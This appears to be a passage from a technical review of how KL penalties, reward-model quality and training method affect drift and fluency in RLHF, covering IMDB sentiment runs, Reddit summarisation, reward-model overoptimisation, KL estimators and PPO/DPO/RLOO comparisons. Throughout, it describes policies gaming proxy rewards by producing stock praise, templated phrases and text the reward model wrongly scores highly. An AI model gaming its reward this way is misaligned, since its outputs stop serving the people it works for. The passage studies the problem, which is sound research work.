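Each run lasted 64,000 steps, and PPO updated the model every 1,280 steps, for a total of 50 updates. Each step was one token, so a whole run covered only about 1,300 continuations, compared with 2 million in Ziegler and colleagues' main runs.

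The controller for β followed the 2019 design, with KL targets of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1. The penalty applies token by token, so these are probably nats per token, or roughly 1, 2.4 and 4.8 nats over a full continuation. Even the loosest is far stricter than the 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token in the 2019 experiments with human judges. (The published formula for the penalty has its two log-probabilities in the wrong order and would reward drift if taken literally. The results make sense only if that is a misprint.)

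| KL target | Sentiment | Perplexity | Type-token ratio in short stretches | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.682 | 0.294 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.680 | 0.297 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.671 | 0.286 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.664 | 0.278 |
| No penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.577 | 0.197 |

Each figure is an average over five random seeds. Perplexity rose by 1.6 between the untrained model and the loosest target, and by another 8.1 without the penalty. Sentiment rose by 0.11 and then by 0.24, so perplexity rose more than twice as much per unit of sentiment in the second step. No run had a target between 0.1 and infinity, so the experiment can't show how far GPT-2 could drift before its perplexity rose sharply, or whether the rise was gradual.

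Perplexity also varied more across seeds in runs without a penalty, with a standard deviation of 1.8, compared with 0.2 at a target of 0.1.

### Three targets with similar results

Ramamurthy and colleagues plotted reward, sentiment and perplexity over the course of training. Without a KL penalty, PPO easily reached high sentiment while perplexity climbed. They conclude from the curves that a KL target of 0.1 lets the model drift too far and lose fluency, and that 0.02 or 0.05 is necessary. The final figures give this little support. Perplexity differs by only 0.05 between the targets of 0.05 and 0.1, much less than the spread between seeds, and is just 0.7 lower at a target of 0.02.

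The controller may have had too little time to separate the three settings. All the runs started with β at 0.1. In the code of RL4LMs, the software library that Ramamurthy and colleagues released with the paper, each adjustment changes β by at most 2%. If the controller acted once per update, 50 updates could raise β to at most 0.27 or lower it to 0.036. The paper gives an update rate twice as high as the code's, which would widen the range to between 0.013 and 0.71. Drift starts at zero, so all three runs began by lowering β in identical steps. The results list the KL targets but not the KL each model reached, and the models' actual drift may have differed less than their targets.

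The penalty was also large compared with the available reward. At β = 0.1, a drift of 0.1 nats on each of 48 tokens subtracts 0.48 points from the reward. The untrained model already averaged 0.489, so training could add at most 0.511. This may be why the penalised models improved so little on sentiment.

### Stock praise

Without the KL penalty, the type-token ratio within short stretches fell by 15%, so the model repeated itself more within a continuation. Distinct-2, the ratio of distinct word pairs to all word pairs across the continuations, fell by a third. The number of word pairs that occurred exactly once in the output fell from about 47,600 to 31,200. At a KL target of 0.1, none of these measures fell by more than about 5%.

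Ramamurthy and colleagues report that the unpenalised model produces positive phrases regardless of context, and their printed samples support this. When prompted with a sober review of *Shame*, Ingmar Bergman's film about war, the model produced a continuation that included "Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies! I highly recommend these movies!" Another prompt summarised a plot about a missing wife, and the continuation described a Christmas film with "a wonderful soundtrack and wonderful characters".

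These sentences are mostly grammatical. The model lost variety and relevance, whereas the unpenalised model of 2019 had lost grammar as well. Several differences between the experiments could explain the milder damage, though Ramamurthy and colleagues didn't test any of them. DistilBERT was trained on film reviews and scored film reviews, while the 2019 classifier was trained on product reviews and scored fiction. The 2022 reward was a probability, which stops rewarding exaggeration sooner than the log-odds used in 2019. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to a probability but 2.3 to the log-odds. The 2022 runs were also very short, and longer training might have done more harm.

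The penalty reduced the stock praise without removing it. The penalised model's continuation of the *Shame* review ended by urging "everyone who plays the role to buy this DVD!!!"

### What readers noticed

The human raters scored the continuations for positive sentiment as well as coherence, with these averages:

| Text | Coherence | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.13 | 3.01 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 3.60 | 3.10 |
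| Supervised fine-tuning on positive reviews | 3.51 | 3.43 |
| PPO with the penalty | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| PPO without the penalty | 3.16 | 4.36 |

Removing the penalty lowered coherence by 0.30 points (p = 0.035), a gap that would be fairly unlikely if the two models were equally coherent. The penalised model scored 0.14 below untrained GPT-2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78). The unpenalised model scored 0.44 below untrained GPT-2, nearly as large a gap as the 0.53 between untrained GPT-2 and human writers.

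The result is less secure than it looks from the p-value, because the raters agreed so little with one another. The three ratings of each text are also not independent evidence about a model, so the true p-value is higher if the test assumed they were.

Some other p-values in the same analysis look wrong. A coherence gap of 0.06 between two models has a p-value of 0.001, although the gap of 0.14 above, from equally large samples, has a p-value of 0.78. Most of the doubtful p-values involve models that had supervised training before reinforcement learning, so they don't directly affect the comparison of PPO with and without the penalty.

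A second pair of models, trained with a variant of PPO called NLPO, gives some support to that comparison. Their coherence was 3.49 with the penalty and 3.16 without it (p = 0.013), nearly the same gap as in the first pair.

Some of the 0.30 points may reflect irrelevance rather than a loss of fluency, since the unpenalised model's praise often ignored the prompt. Raters compared only two levels of control, with and without the penalty, so their ratings don't show whether a target of 0.02 produces text that reads better than a target of 0.1 does.

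### Other causes of higher perplexity

It isn't clear which kind of perplexity these experiments measured. Ramamurthy and colleagues label it "Perplexity (GPT-2)", which could mean that a frozen GPT-2 scored the continuations or that the trained GPT-2 scored human-written reviews. Macocco and colleagues found that repetition tends to lower perplexity under a frozen model, so the unpenalised model's rise to 41.9 is a little surprising if a frozen model did the scoring. But if the trained model scored human reviews, supervised fine-tuning on reviews should have lowered perplexity, and instead perplexity rose to 35.5. The 41.9 would then mean only that the unpenalised model had become worse at predicting ordinary reviews.

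The supervised model helps test whether perplexity measures fluency. Its perplexity was 1.7 points higher than that of PPO with a target of 0.1, yet readers found the two about equally coherent. This is weak evidence against perplexity, because the study could hardly have detected the expected difference in coherence. Between PPO with and without the penalty, perplexity differed by 8.1 points and coherence by 0.30. At the same rate, a 1.7-point rise in perplexity would lower coherence by about 0.06 points.

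When PPO started from the supervised model, perplexity ended at 35.0 with a KL target of 0.1 and at 42.9 with no penalty. So the penalty kept perplexity close to that of the starting model, whether that was 32.2 or 35.5.

Even the small rise in perplexity under the KL penalty, from 32.2 to 33.8, may have little to do with optimising for positive sentiment. In a test of how much data the classifier needed, Ramamurthy and colleagues included a run whose classifier was trained on no labelled reviews. Its scores contained no useful information about sentiment, and the model's sentiment score stayed at 0.492, but perplexity still rose to 33.6. Most of the rise with a properly trained classifier could therefore be a side effect of PPO updates in general.

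When the classifier was only partly trained, on 2,000 or 10,000 labelled reviews instead of 20,000, perplexity was higher, at about 36 instead of 33.5, while sentiment was much the same. The spread between seeds was wide, but the pattern is what one would expect if a less accurate reward model leads PPO to produce stranger text.

The largest effect came from the discount factor, γ, which has nothing to do with the reward model. The classifier scores a continuation only when it is complete. PPO passes the credit back to earlier tokens and multiplies it by γ for each token of distance. With γ = 0.95, the first of 48 tokens gets about 9% of the final score. With γ = 1, it gets all of it. (The paper's text gives 0.95 as the standard value, but its list of settings gives 0.99, at which the share would be 62%.)

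Setting γ to 1 raised PPO's perplexity to 41.0 with the KL control still on. This may be partly because γ changes the balance between reward and penalty. Each token's own KL penalty always counts in full, but when γ is below 1, the classifier's score is discounted for early tokens. Removing the discount gives the score more influence over those tokens, much as lowering β would.

However, the text stayed as varied as untrained GPT-2's, with a distinct-2 of 0.295, and sentiment rose only to 0.651. Both models had a perplexity of about 41, but the one trained without a penalty had shifted towards repetitive stock praise. Ramamurthy and colleagues didn't collect human ratings for the penalised model, so we don't know whether readers would have found it less fluent. A very low discount factor also raised perplexity, to 35.9 at γ = 0.5, with almost no gain in sentiment.

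### Masking unlikely tokens

Ramamurthy and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning on language models was unstable largely because there are so many possible actions. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens at every position. Their variant of PPO, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), narrows the choice in the following way:

1. It keeps a second copy of the model and refreshes it only every few updates.
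2. At each position, it ranks the tokens by the probability that the copy assigns them, and keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a threshold p, usually 0.9.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero when the model in training writes its next samples.

The model can then no longer stumble on a very unlikely word, receive a high score for it and learn to use it again.

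The effect on the main results was small:

| Method | Sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, target 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| NLPO, target 0.1 | 0.611 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| PPO, no penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |
| NLPO, no penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 | 0.201 |

Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that NLPO achieves better sentiment and perplexity than PPO, but at these settings the differences are smaller than the spread between seeds. Readers also rated the two methods almost identically for coherence. NLPO did somewhat better when it refreshed the copy every 20 updates, with a sentiment score of 0.637 and a perplexity of 32.7, against 0.605 and 33.5 for PPO. This gain is modest, and the search over settings that produced it may have made NLPO look better than it is.

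NLPO couldn't replace the KL penalty, probably because its mask comes from a copy of the model that is regularly updated during training. Suppose training has made "recommend" 95% likely after "I highly". After the next update, the copy will give it the same probability, and with p = 0.9 the mask will leave "recommend" as the only choice. The mask slows sudden changes, but nothing keeps it close to the original GPT-2, so it can lock in a gradual drift towards stock phrases.

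### A starting model that writes badly

The KL penalty suited the film-review task because GPT-2 already wrote passable reviews. Ramamurthy and colleagues also tried CommonGen, in which a model must write a sensible sentence using a given set of words. They used T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, which is very poor at CommonGen without training on the task. Without that training, it included 91% of the required words, but its output had little in common with the sentences people wrote.

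The KL penalty helped little here. PPO taught T5 to repeat parts of its input, even after the researchers deducted a point for copying. They explain that when the starting model does badly at a task, the penalty pushes the trained model towards nonsense. Starting from a supervised model, and using it as the reference, solved the problem. For this task, the researchers measured naturalness with SPICE, which compares the output with human-written sentences. The untrained model scored 0.115. PPO rewarded with METEOR, a measure of word overlap, scored 0.161 when it started from the untrained model and 0.295 when it started from the supervised one. Supervised training alone scored 0.299, so the natural sentences came from the better starting model, and reinforcement learning added nothing on this measure.

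### Resetting the model

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another way to limit drift, Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023. The method keeps a running average of the model's weights during training. At regular intervals, it replaces the model's weights with this average, then resets the average to the original weights.

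The average moves away from the original weights slowly. If each step keeps 99% of the old average and adds 1% of the current model, the original weights still make up 37% of the average after 100 steps. A reset at that point moves the model much of the way back toward its starting point but keeps some of what it has learned.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested the method on IMDB sentiment, where it beat all their baselines. It generally reached higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. It also improved a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B, which is about 60 times the size of the GPT-2 model in the 2022 experiment. The better balance of reward and drift is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the text was more fluent.

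An Elastic Reset moves the model in training back towards its starting point. Later methods often reset the reference model instead, replacing it with a more recent version of the model in training. In 2025, researchers working on reasoning models did this because, after enough training, the KL penalty becomes much larger than the reward and stops further progress. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that lowering β when the reward stalled worked less well than resetting the reference. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, both large models from 2025, dropped the KL penalty, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it.

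*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later measurement on GPT-2, using a different task from the 2022 experiment. The task was built from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that can lead models into toxic text. RLHF raised the average reward to 4.29, from 3.58 before fine-tuning. Perplexity was 174 before fine-tuning, 123 after supervised fine-tuning and 147 after RLHF. RLHF therefore appears to harm fluency compared with the supervised model but improve it compared with GPT-2 before fine-tuning. These figures come from a single seed and don't vary the KL penalty, so they can't confirm the pattern in the film reviews.

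## Whether the KL coefficient improves the trade-off or only slows the drift

In Ramamurthy and colleagues' film-review experiment, the penalised models kept their perplexity low, but their sentiment scores also rose less. All the runs were the same length, so the unpenalised model had probably just drifted further. If the researchers had stopped it when its sentiment score first reached 0.6, its text might have been as fluent as the penalised models'. To tell whether the KL coefficient β improves the trade-off or only slows the drift, we need to compare runs at equal drift or equal reward.

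### Reddit summaries under increasing optimisation

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. PPO started from a supervised model, which was also the reference model. They fixed β for each run instead of using the 2019 controller, and reported the resulting KL. With the same 1.3-billion-parameter starting model and the same reward model, β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving β multiplied the drift by five.

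In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers compared human-written summaries with summaries from policies trained with a range of KL coefficients. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, human preference fell behind what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

The paper plots these preference rates without listing them, but it gives figures for the final models, which used newer reward models and a β of 0.05. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries, at 18 nats, to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries, at 14 nats, 70% of the time, according to *learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's blog post about the work. Adjusting for length reduced this to 65%.

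These rates measure general quality. Labellers also rated coherence, which is closer to fluency, on a scale from 1 to 7. A coherent summary had to be easy to understand and free of English errors, and ease of understanding mattered more. The final models scored higher on coherence than the supervised ones, so 14 to 18 nats of drift did no visible harm. For summaries near the length limit, that drift is 0.3 to 0.4 nats per token, close to the levels at which the 2019 story continuations stayed readable.

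The most heavily optimised policy reached 250 nats, or more than 5 per token. OpenAI shows how increasing optimisation changed the summary of one post, in which a 28-year-old wonders whether he is too old to start gymnastics. Under the lightest optimisation, the summary is about whether it is too late to become a "gymnaste". The next one is grammatical but contains the question "Is it too late for me given I live in San Jose CA?" The last begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a profane plea for a change of policy.

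The first eight samples from this policy in the paper's appendix all contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and a triple question mark, and six contain "stubbornly". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. The model filled in one template differently each time, whereas the unpenalised GPT-2 of 2019 wrote the same string for every prompt. Few words repeat within a summary, so a type-token ratio for single summaries would probably miss the problem, but counting repeated phrases across summaries would reveal it.

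Tests of the final reward models suggest where some of this came from. The smaller one scored a summary higher about 66% of the time when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell stories rather than ask for advice. Several of the over-optimised summaries end with "pls halp". The reward models also didn't reliably penalise repetition. The smaller model scored a post's title above the same title written twice 85% of the time, but the larger one did so only 58% of the time.

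### A reward model in place of people

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at hundreds of points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and held back the rest for testing. They then used PPO to train a policy on a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

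The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the curve well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy π_init, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Later work fitted the same formula to DPO.

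The derivative, α − β − β log d, is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain peaks at β·d. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the value of d at the peak. Since KL is d², a policy has lost everything it gained once its KL reaches e², or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak.

With invented constants of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 55 nats with a gain of 1.5 points and returns to its starting value at 403 nats. If β falls to 0.18, the peak moves to 106 nats and the gain rises to 1.9. In the experiments, larger proxy models had a smaller fitted β while α stayed about the same, so a better reward model improved the trade-off itself. More training data for the proxy also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

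Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

### Overlapping curves

All of those runs had a KL coefficient of zero. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold-score curves overlapped when plotted against KL, so a policy's gold score depended on how far it had drifted, not on the coefficient. A higher coefficient made the drift level off earlier, and the gold score levelled off with it. Gao and colleagues compare this to early stopping, since training without a penalty and stopping at the right moment would have given the same gold score in this experiment.

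The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL. This fits the theory, because the optimal policy for the penalised objective has the highest average proxy score possible at its KL. But the gold score at that KL did not measurably improve, so the policy was presumably exploiting the proxy's errors.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows drift from the initial model even when the KL coefficient is zero. The researchers don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

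Lambert disagrees with Gao and colleagues, writing in a textbook that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, though training may take more steps to reach that KL. Lambert states this as a general rule, whereas Gao and colleagues measured one setup. Their result is therefore the stronger evidence for that setup but may not hold elsewhere.

### What the gold score implies about fluency

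The gold score doesn't measure fluency. In one example from the paper, the researchers sampled many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. "A sponge" has a gold score of 0.48, a readable but wrong answer about tornadoes scores −0.34, and a long-winded one about potholes scores 0.55. The gold score can therefore fall because the content gets worse, even if the prose stays fluent. The gold model and the proxies are also all GPT-3 models, so they may make the same errors, in which case some garbled text could keep a high gold score.

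The experiment makes it plausible that early stopping protects fluency about as well as a KL penalty does, because badly garbled answers would probably lower the gold score. But two policies with the same KL and gold score could still differ in fluency. The penalised policy might be less fluent because it exploits the proxy more at the same KL, or more fluent if less of its drift is random damage from training. Comparing the two policies' perplexity or human fluency ratings at equal KL would help settle the question.

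### Constraints other than distance

Later work suggests that the trade-off can improve, but through constraints other than the KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares several KL coefficients with BSPO, a method that tries to limit the policy to answers the reward model can score reliably. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose consistently only near the starting model, while BSPO avoided over-optimisation at larger KL values. According to the paper, this is because a policy's KL from the starting model doesn't show whether the reward model is accurate on its answers. A policy can move far from the starting model without harm if it still gives familiar kinds of answers, but even a small move towards unusual answers can exploit an error in the reward model.

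*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL regularisation does not mitigate reward errors with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The KL penalty for writing a rare text grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, and heavy-tailed errors can grow faster than that. For example, if a policy wrote a gibberish string 1% of the time and otherwise matched the reference model, which gives that string a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, its KL would be about 0.94 nats. If the reward model mistakenly gave the string 1,000 points, the average reward would rise by about 10, and the penalty would outweigh that gain only if the KL coefficient exceeded about 10.

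*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient. This favours policies whose reward doesn't change sharply when their parameters change slightly. The idea is that a reward model's errors often appear as narrow peaks, where a small change in formatting greatly increases the reward. With GPT as the judge, the method had a higher win rate than a KL penalty, but this doesn't show which method keeps text more fluent.

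### What a strong penalty costs

A strong penalty limits what the model can learn. One of Stiennon and colleagues' early runs, at β = 0.35, ended only 1.8 nats from the reference model. A policy that close keeps most of that model's strengths and faults.

Even a weak penalty can lower the reward. In a 2026 lecture, Lambert describes TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but reduced the reward, so the final recipe has none. Training for GLM-5, a large 2026 model, also dropped the penalty, to speed up improvement. Lambert explains that in long tasks with many tool calls, the urgent problem is drift between the model being trained and the slightly different version that generated its samples. A penalty on distance from the starting model doesn't target that drift.

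A stronger KL penalty can help a model keep its other abilities. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tried coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and found that larger ones partly reduced forgetting. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a much better balance between forgetting and the gains from training.

A less expected cost appears in Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*. They report that a higher β made summaries emotionally flatter:

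| Model | Variance of sentiment | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.210 | 35.8 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 0.184 | 36.2 |
| PPO, β = 0.10 | 0.121 | 36.8 |
| PPO, β = 0.20 | 0.073 | 37.1 |

ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary. Raising β should pull the policy back towards the supervised model, which was the reference, but both measures moved further from the supervised model's values as β rose. The paper attributes this to the KL penalty suppressing emotional words, but a penalty for diverging from the reference model shouldn't suppress words that the reference model itself uses. Without an explanation for the trend, the table is weak evidence that a high β flattens prose.

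### Why β = 0.05 means different things in different code

β values from different experiments are hard to compare even when the reward scales match, because implementations differ in many small ways. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly reproduced OpenAI's Reddit summarisation work and listed more than 20 implementation details that mattered. Two papers from 2025 examine one such detail, the way the code computes and applies the KL term.

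PPO code usually subtracts the KL term from the reward and treats it as a fixed number when computing the gradient. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2024 that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, instead adds the term to the training loss and differentiates through it. Programs also estimate KL from samples with different formulas. With δ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), the common ones are

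- k₁ = −log δ
- k₂ = ½(log δ)²
- k₃ = δ − 1 − log δ

Both k₁ and k₃ average to the true KL, because δ − 1 averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Developers often prefer k₃ because it usually varies less from sample to sample. However, *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a good estimate of KL can still have the wrong gradient.

In each version, the penalty's gradient is a coefficient c multiplied by ∇ log π(y|x). A positive c lowers the probability of the sampled answer, and a negative c raises it. Treating a whole answer as one action, as Liu and colleagues do, gives these values of c before multiplication by β:

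| Policy's probability relative to the reference | k₁ in reward, or k₂ in loss | k₃ in loss | k₃ in reward | k₁ in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.61 | 0.99 | 3.62 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half | −0.69 | −1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| One hundredth | −4.61 | −99 | 94.4 | 1 |

The first column of coefficients matches the true KL gradient. With k₃ in the loss, as in GRPO, c cannot exceed 1, however much the policy overuses an answer. The top row matters most for fluency, because gibberish and stock phrases are texts that the policy makes far more likely than the reference model does. At the same β, GRPO's KL term discourages an answer that has become 100 times more likely only about a fifth as strongly as PPO's does.

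With k₁ in the loss, c is always 1, so the reference model has no influence. The term's average gradient is zero because probabilities sum to one (Σ π ∇ log π = ∇ Σ π = 0), so the term adds only noise. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β = 0.5. The run was nearly indistinguishable from one without a penalty. In the same setup, k₂ in the loss held the model closer to the reference than k₃ did.

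Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Training was stable with k₁ in the reward, which also gave better results on mathematics and other subjects. It was also stable with k₃ in the loss, despite the biased gradient. With k₁ in the loss, training became unstable at several values of β, perhaps because of the added noise. With k₃ in the reward, training collapsed, possibly because this version lowers the probability of answers that the policy has already made too rare (bottom row of the table).

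Shah and colleagues also show that placing the KL term in the loss leaves out part of the gradient. The missing part adjusts each token's probability according to the drift of the whole answer, including the tokens that follow it. Without it, the penalty does less to discourage a token that starts a repetitive loop, although neither paper measured repetition or fluency.

Stiennon and colleagues put the KL penalty in the reward, with a coefficient β of 0.05. According to Lambert, the current training library open-instruct also uses a β of 0.05, but puts the penalty in the loss. The two setups don't necessarily keep a model equally close to its reference.

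Comparing the KL each run reached is more informative, but only between runs that use the same method. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the initial model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to reach the same gold score. Stiennon and colleagues likewise found that labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good when their average reward was the same, although PPO had drifted further.

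## PPO and DPO compared on the same dialogue data

Best-of-n sampling reached a given reward with less drift than PPO, so drift can depend on the training method as well as the KL coefficient. The 2023 paper that introduced DPO gave the first evidence that DPO improves on PPO.

Rafailov and colleagues trained the large version of GPT-2 to generate positive continuations of film reviews from their first two to eight tokens. A supervised model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A sentiment classifier ranked them, which gave six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all. The researchers ran PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and DPO with β between 0.05 and 5. Every 100 training steps, they measured average sentiment and KL from the reference model.

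DPO had the higher sentiment score at every KL value. It even beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain PPO's lower scores. PPO was probably optimising poorly, as it had in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments.

A model that reaches the same sentiment with a lower KL may well write more naturally, but the experiment had no separate measure of fluency to confirm this. The same classifier supplied the training labels and the test scores, so any text it wrongly scored highly would have counted as a success. GPT-2's gibberish got a near-perfect score in the same way in 2019.

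### Summaries and dialogue in the 2023 paper

Rafailov and colleagues also compared the methods on Reddit summaries, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always picks its most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often, and PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J before any fine-tuning.

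Human judges noticed the same weakness, preferring PPO's summaries at temperature 1 to its summaries at temperature 0 only 17% of the time. DPO's summaries at temperature 0.25 beat the same temperature 0 PPO summaries 58% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's unmodified probabilities, which are also the ones the KL penalty is defined on. The judges therefore usually preferred the PPO model's most probable text to its typical samples. They recorded only which summary they preferred, so the losses could reflect odd wording, wrong content or both.

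The paper has no working PPO model for dialogue. The researchers tried a public one trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dialogues, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. They used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

The printed dialogue samples suggest that DPO answers run on rather than turn into gibberish. The sentences are mostly grammatical, but two of the four answers continue until they hit the length limit. A third, asked for 7 plus 2, correctly gives nine and then explains an invented "arithmetic-prefix method" for memorising numbers. GPT-4 preferred one of the two answers that hit the limit, an overview of the civil rights movement, to the reference answer, so a model can run on and still win the comparison.

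In the paper, only unlikelihood training, a version of DPO without its weighting, collapsed outright. Its summaries began with a few relevant words and then repeated "when" dozens of times.

### How RLOO works

*Back to Basics* provides the missing comparison of PPO and DPO on dialogue data. Researchers at Cohere trained the same starting model with PPO, DPO and several simpler methods, the most successful of which was RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out).

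PPO treats every token as a separate decision. Since the reward model scores only complete answers, PPO trains an extra network, called the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, can treat the whole answer as one decision, and RLOO builds on it:

1. The model writes k answers to the same prompt (two or four in this study).
2. Each answer receives a total reward R, which is its reward-model score minus the KL penalty.
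3. The program subtracts from each R the average R of the other answers.
4. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive result and lowers that of answers with a negative one.

If four answers have total rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1, RLOO gives them advantages of 2.67, 0, 0 and −2.67. Training then makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, while the two middle answers have no effect. RLOO needs no critic, so it keeps one fewer model in memory.

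With two answers, the update is

(R₁ − R₂)/2 · (∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x))

This closely resembles a DPO step, which also raises one answer's log-probability and lowers another's. But RLOO compares answers the model has just written, and its R includes the KL penalty, so the update shrinks to zero when β times the difference in log-ratios equals the gap in reward-model scores, and reverses when it exceeds that gap. For any single pair, DPO's update weakens as the difference in log-ratios grows but never reverses.

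### Results with Llama-7B

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B on the preferred answers from the 112,000 training pairs in the HH data, and trained a reward model on the same pairs. According to the appendix, β was 0.10 for every method. At test time, the models generated answers greedily, always taking the most probable token, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was more helpful than the preferred answer in the dataset.

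| Method | Win rate | Mean length (tokens) | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers | 64.1% | 60.6 | 27.6 | 0.43 |
| RLOO, 2 answers | 62.2% | 58.6 | 29.2 | 0.44 |
| DPO | 61.9% | 104.4 | 33.8 | 0.39 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 55.3% | 47.2 | 27.2 | 0.50 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 52.3% | 39.1 | 39.0 | 0.54 |
| PPO | 32.0% | 16.5 | 40.4 | 0.60 |

DPO beat PPO by 30 points on win rate and had the lower perplexity. The perplexity was measured on the preferred answers in the test set, which none of these models wrote, so it isn't good evidence that DPO kept the model more fluent. The perplexities correspond to a typical probability per token of 3.0% under DPO, 2.5% under PPO and 3.6% under RLOO with four answers.

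The difference in answer length could explain PPO's higher perplexity without any loss of fluency. Suppose a preferred answer has 50 tokens, and a model that usually writes one sentence gives a 99% probability of stopping at the end of each of the first two sentences. Each time the answer continues, its log-probability falls by log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. Two continuations therefore add about 0.18 nats per token to the loss. The actual gap between PPO and DPO is log 40.4 − log 33.8, which is also about 0.18. The example is invented, but it shows that a model could have a perplexity as high as PPO's just because it gives too much probability to shorter answers.

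Length also distorts the diversity figures. The study reports a distinct-1 of 0.10 for RLOO. If this were calculated per answer, a typical 60-token answer would contain only six different tokens. The printed answers are far more varied, so the ratios must come from pooled text, and DPO's pool was six times as large as PPO's.

### What the samples show

The appendix prints each model's answer to why it hurts to stretch too hard. PPO's answer is one fluent sentence: "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." RLOO with four answers begins with the same sentence, then adds an explanation and advice.

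DPO's answer has five grammatical sentences totalling 93 words, but it uses "minor" six times and twice warns of "minor muscle soreness or even minor injury". Its first 36 words are about as varied as RLOO's whole answer, which is the same length (30 different words against 31). The repetition comes later, with only ten new words in the last three sentences, which total 49 words. On this prompt, DPO wrote the more repetitive text despite having the better perplexity.

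One prompt isn't enough to show how often this happens, and greedy decoding may have made the repetition more likely. In the printed summaries of a Reddit post about caffeine, DPO's output reads as naturally as the others.

### The missing starting model

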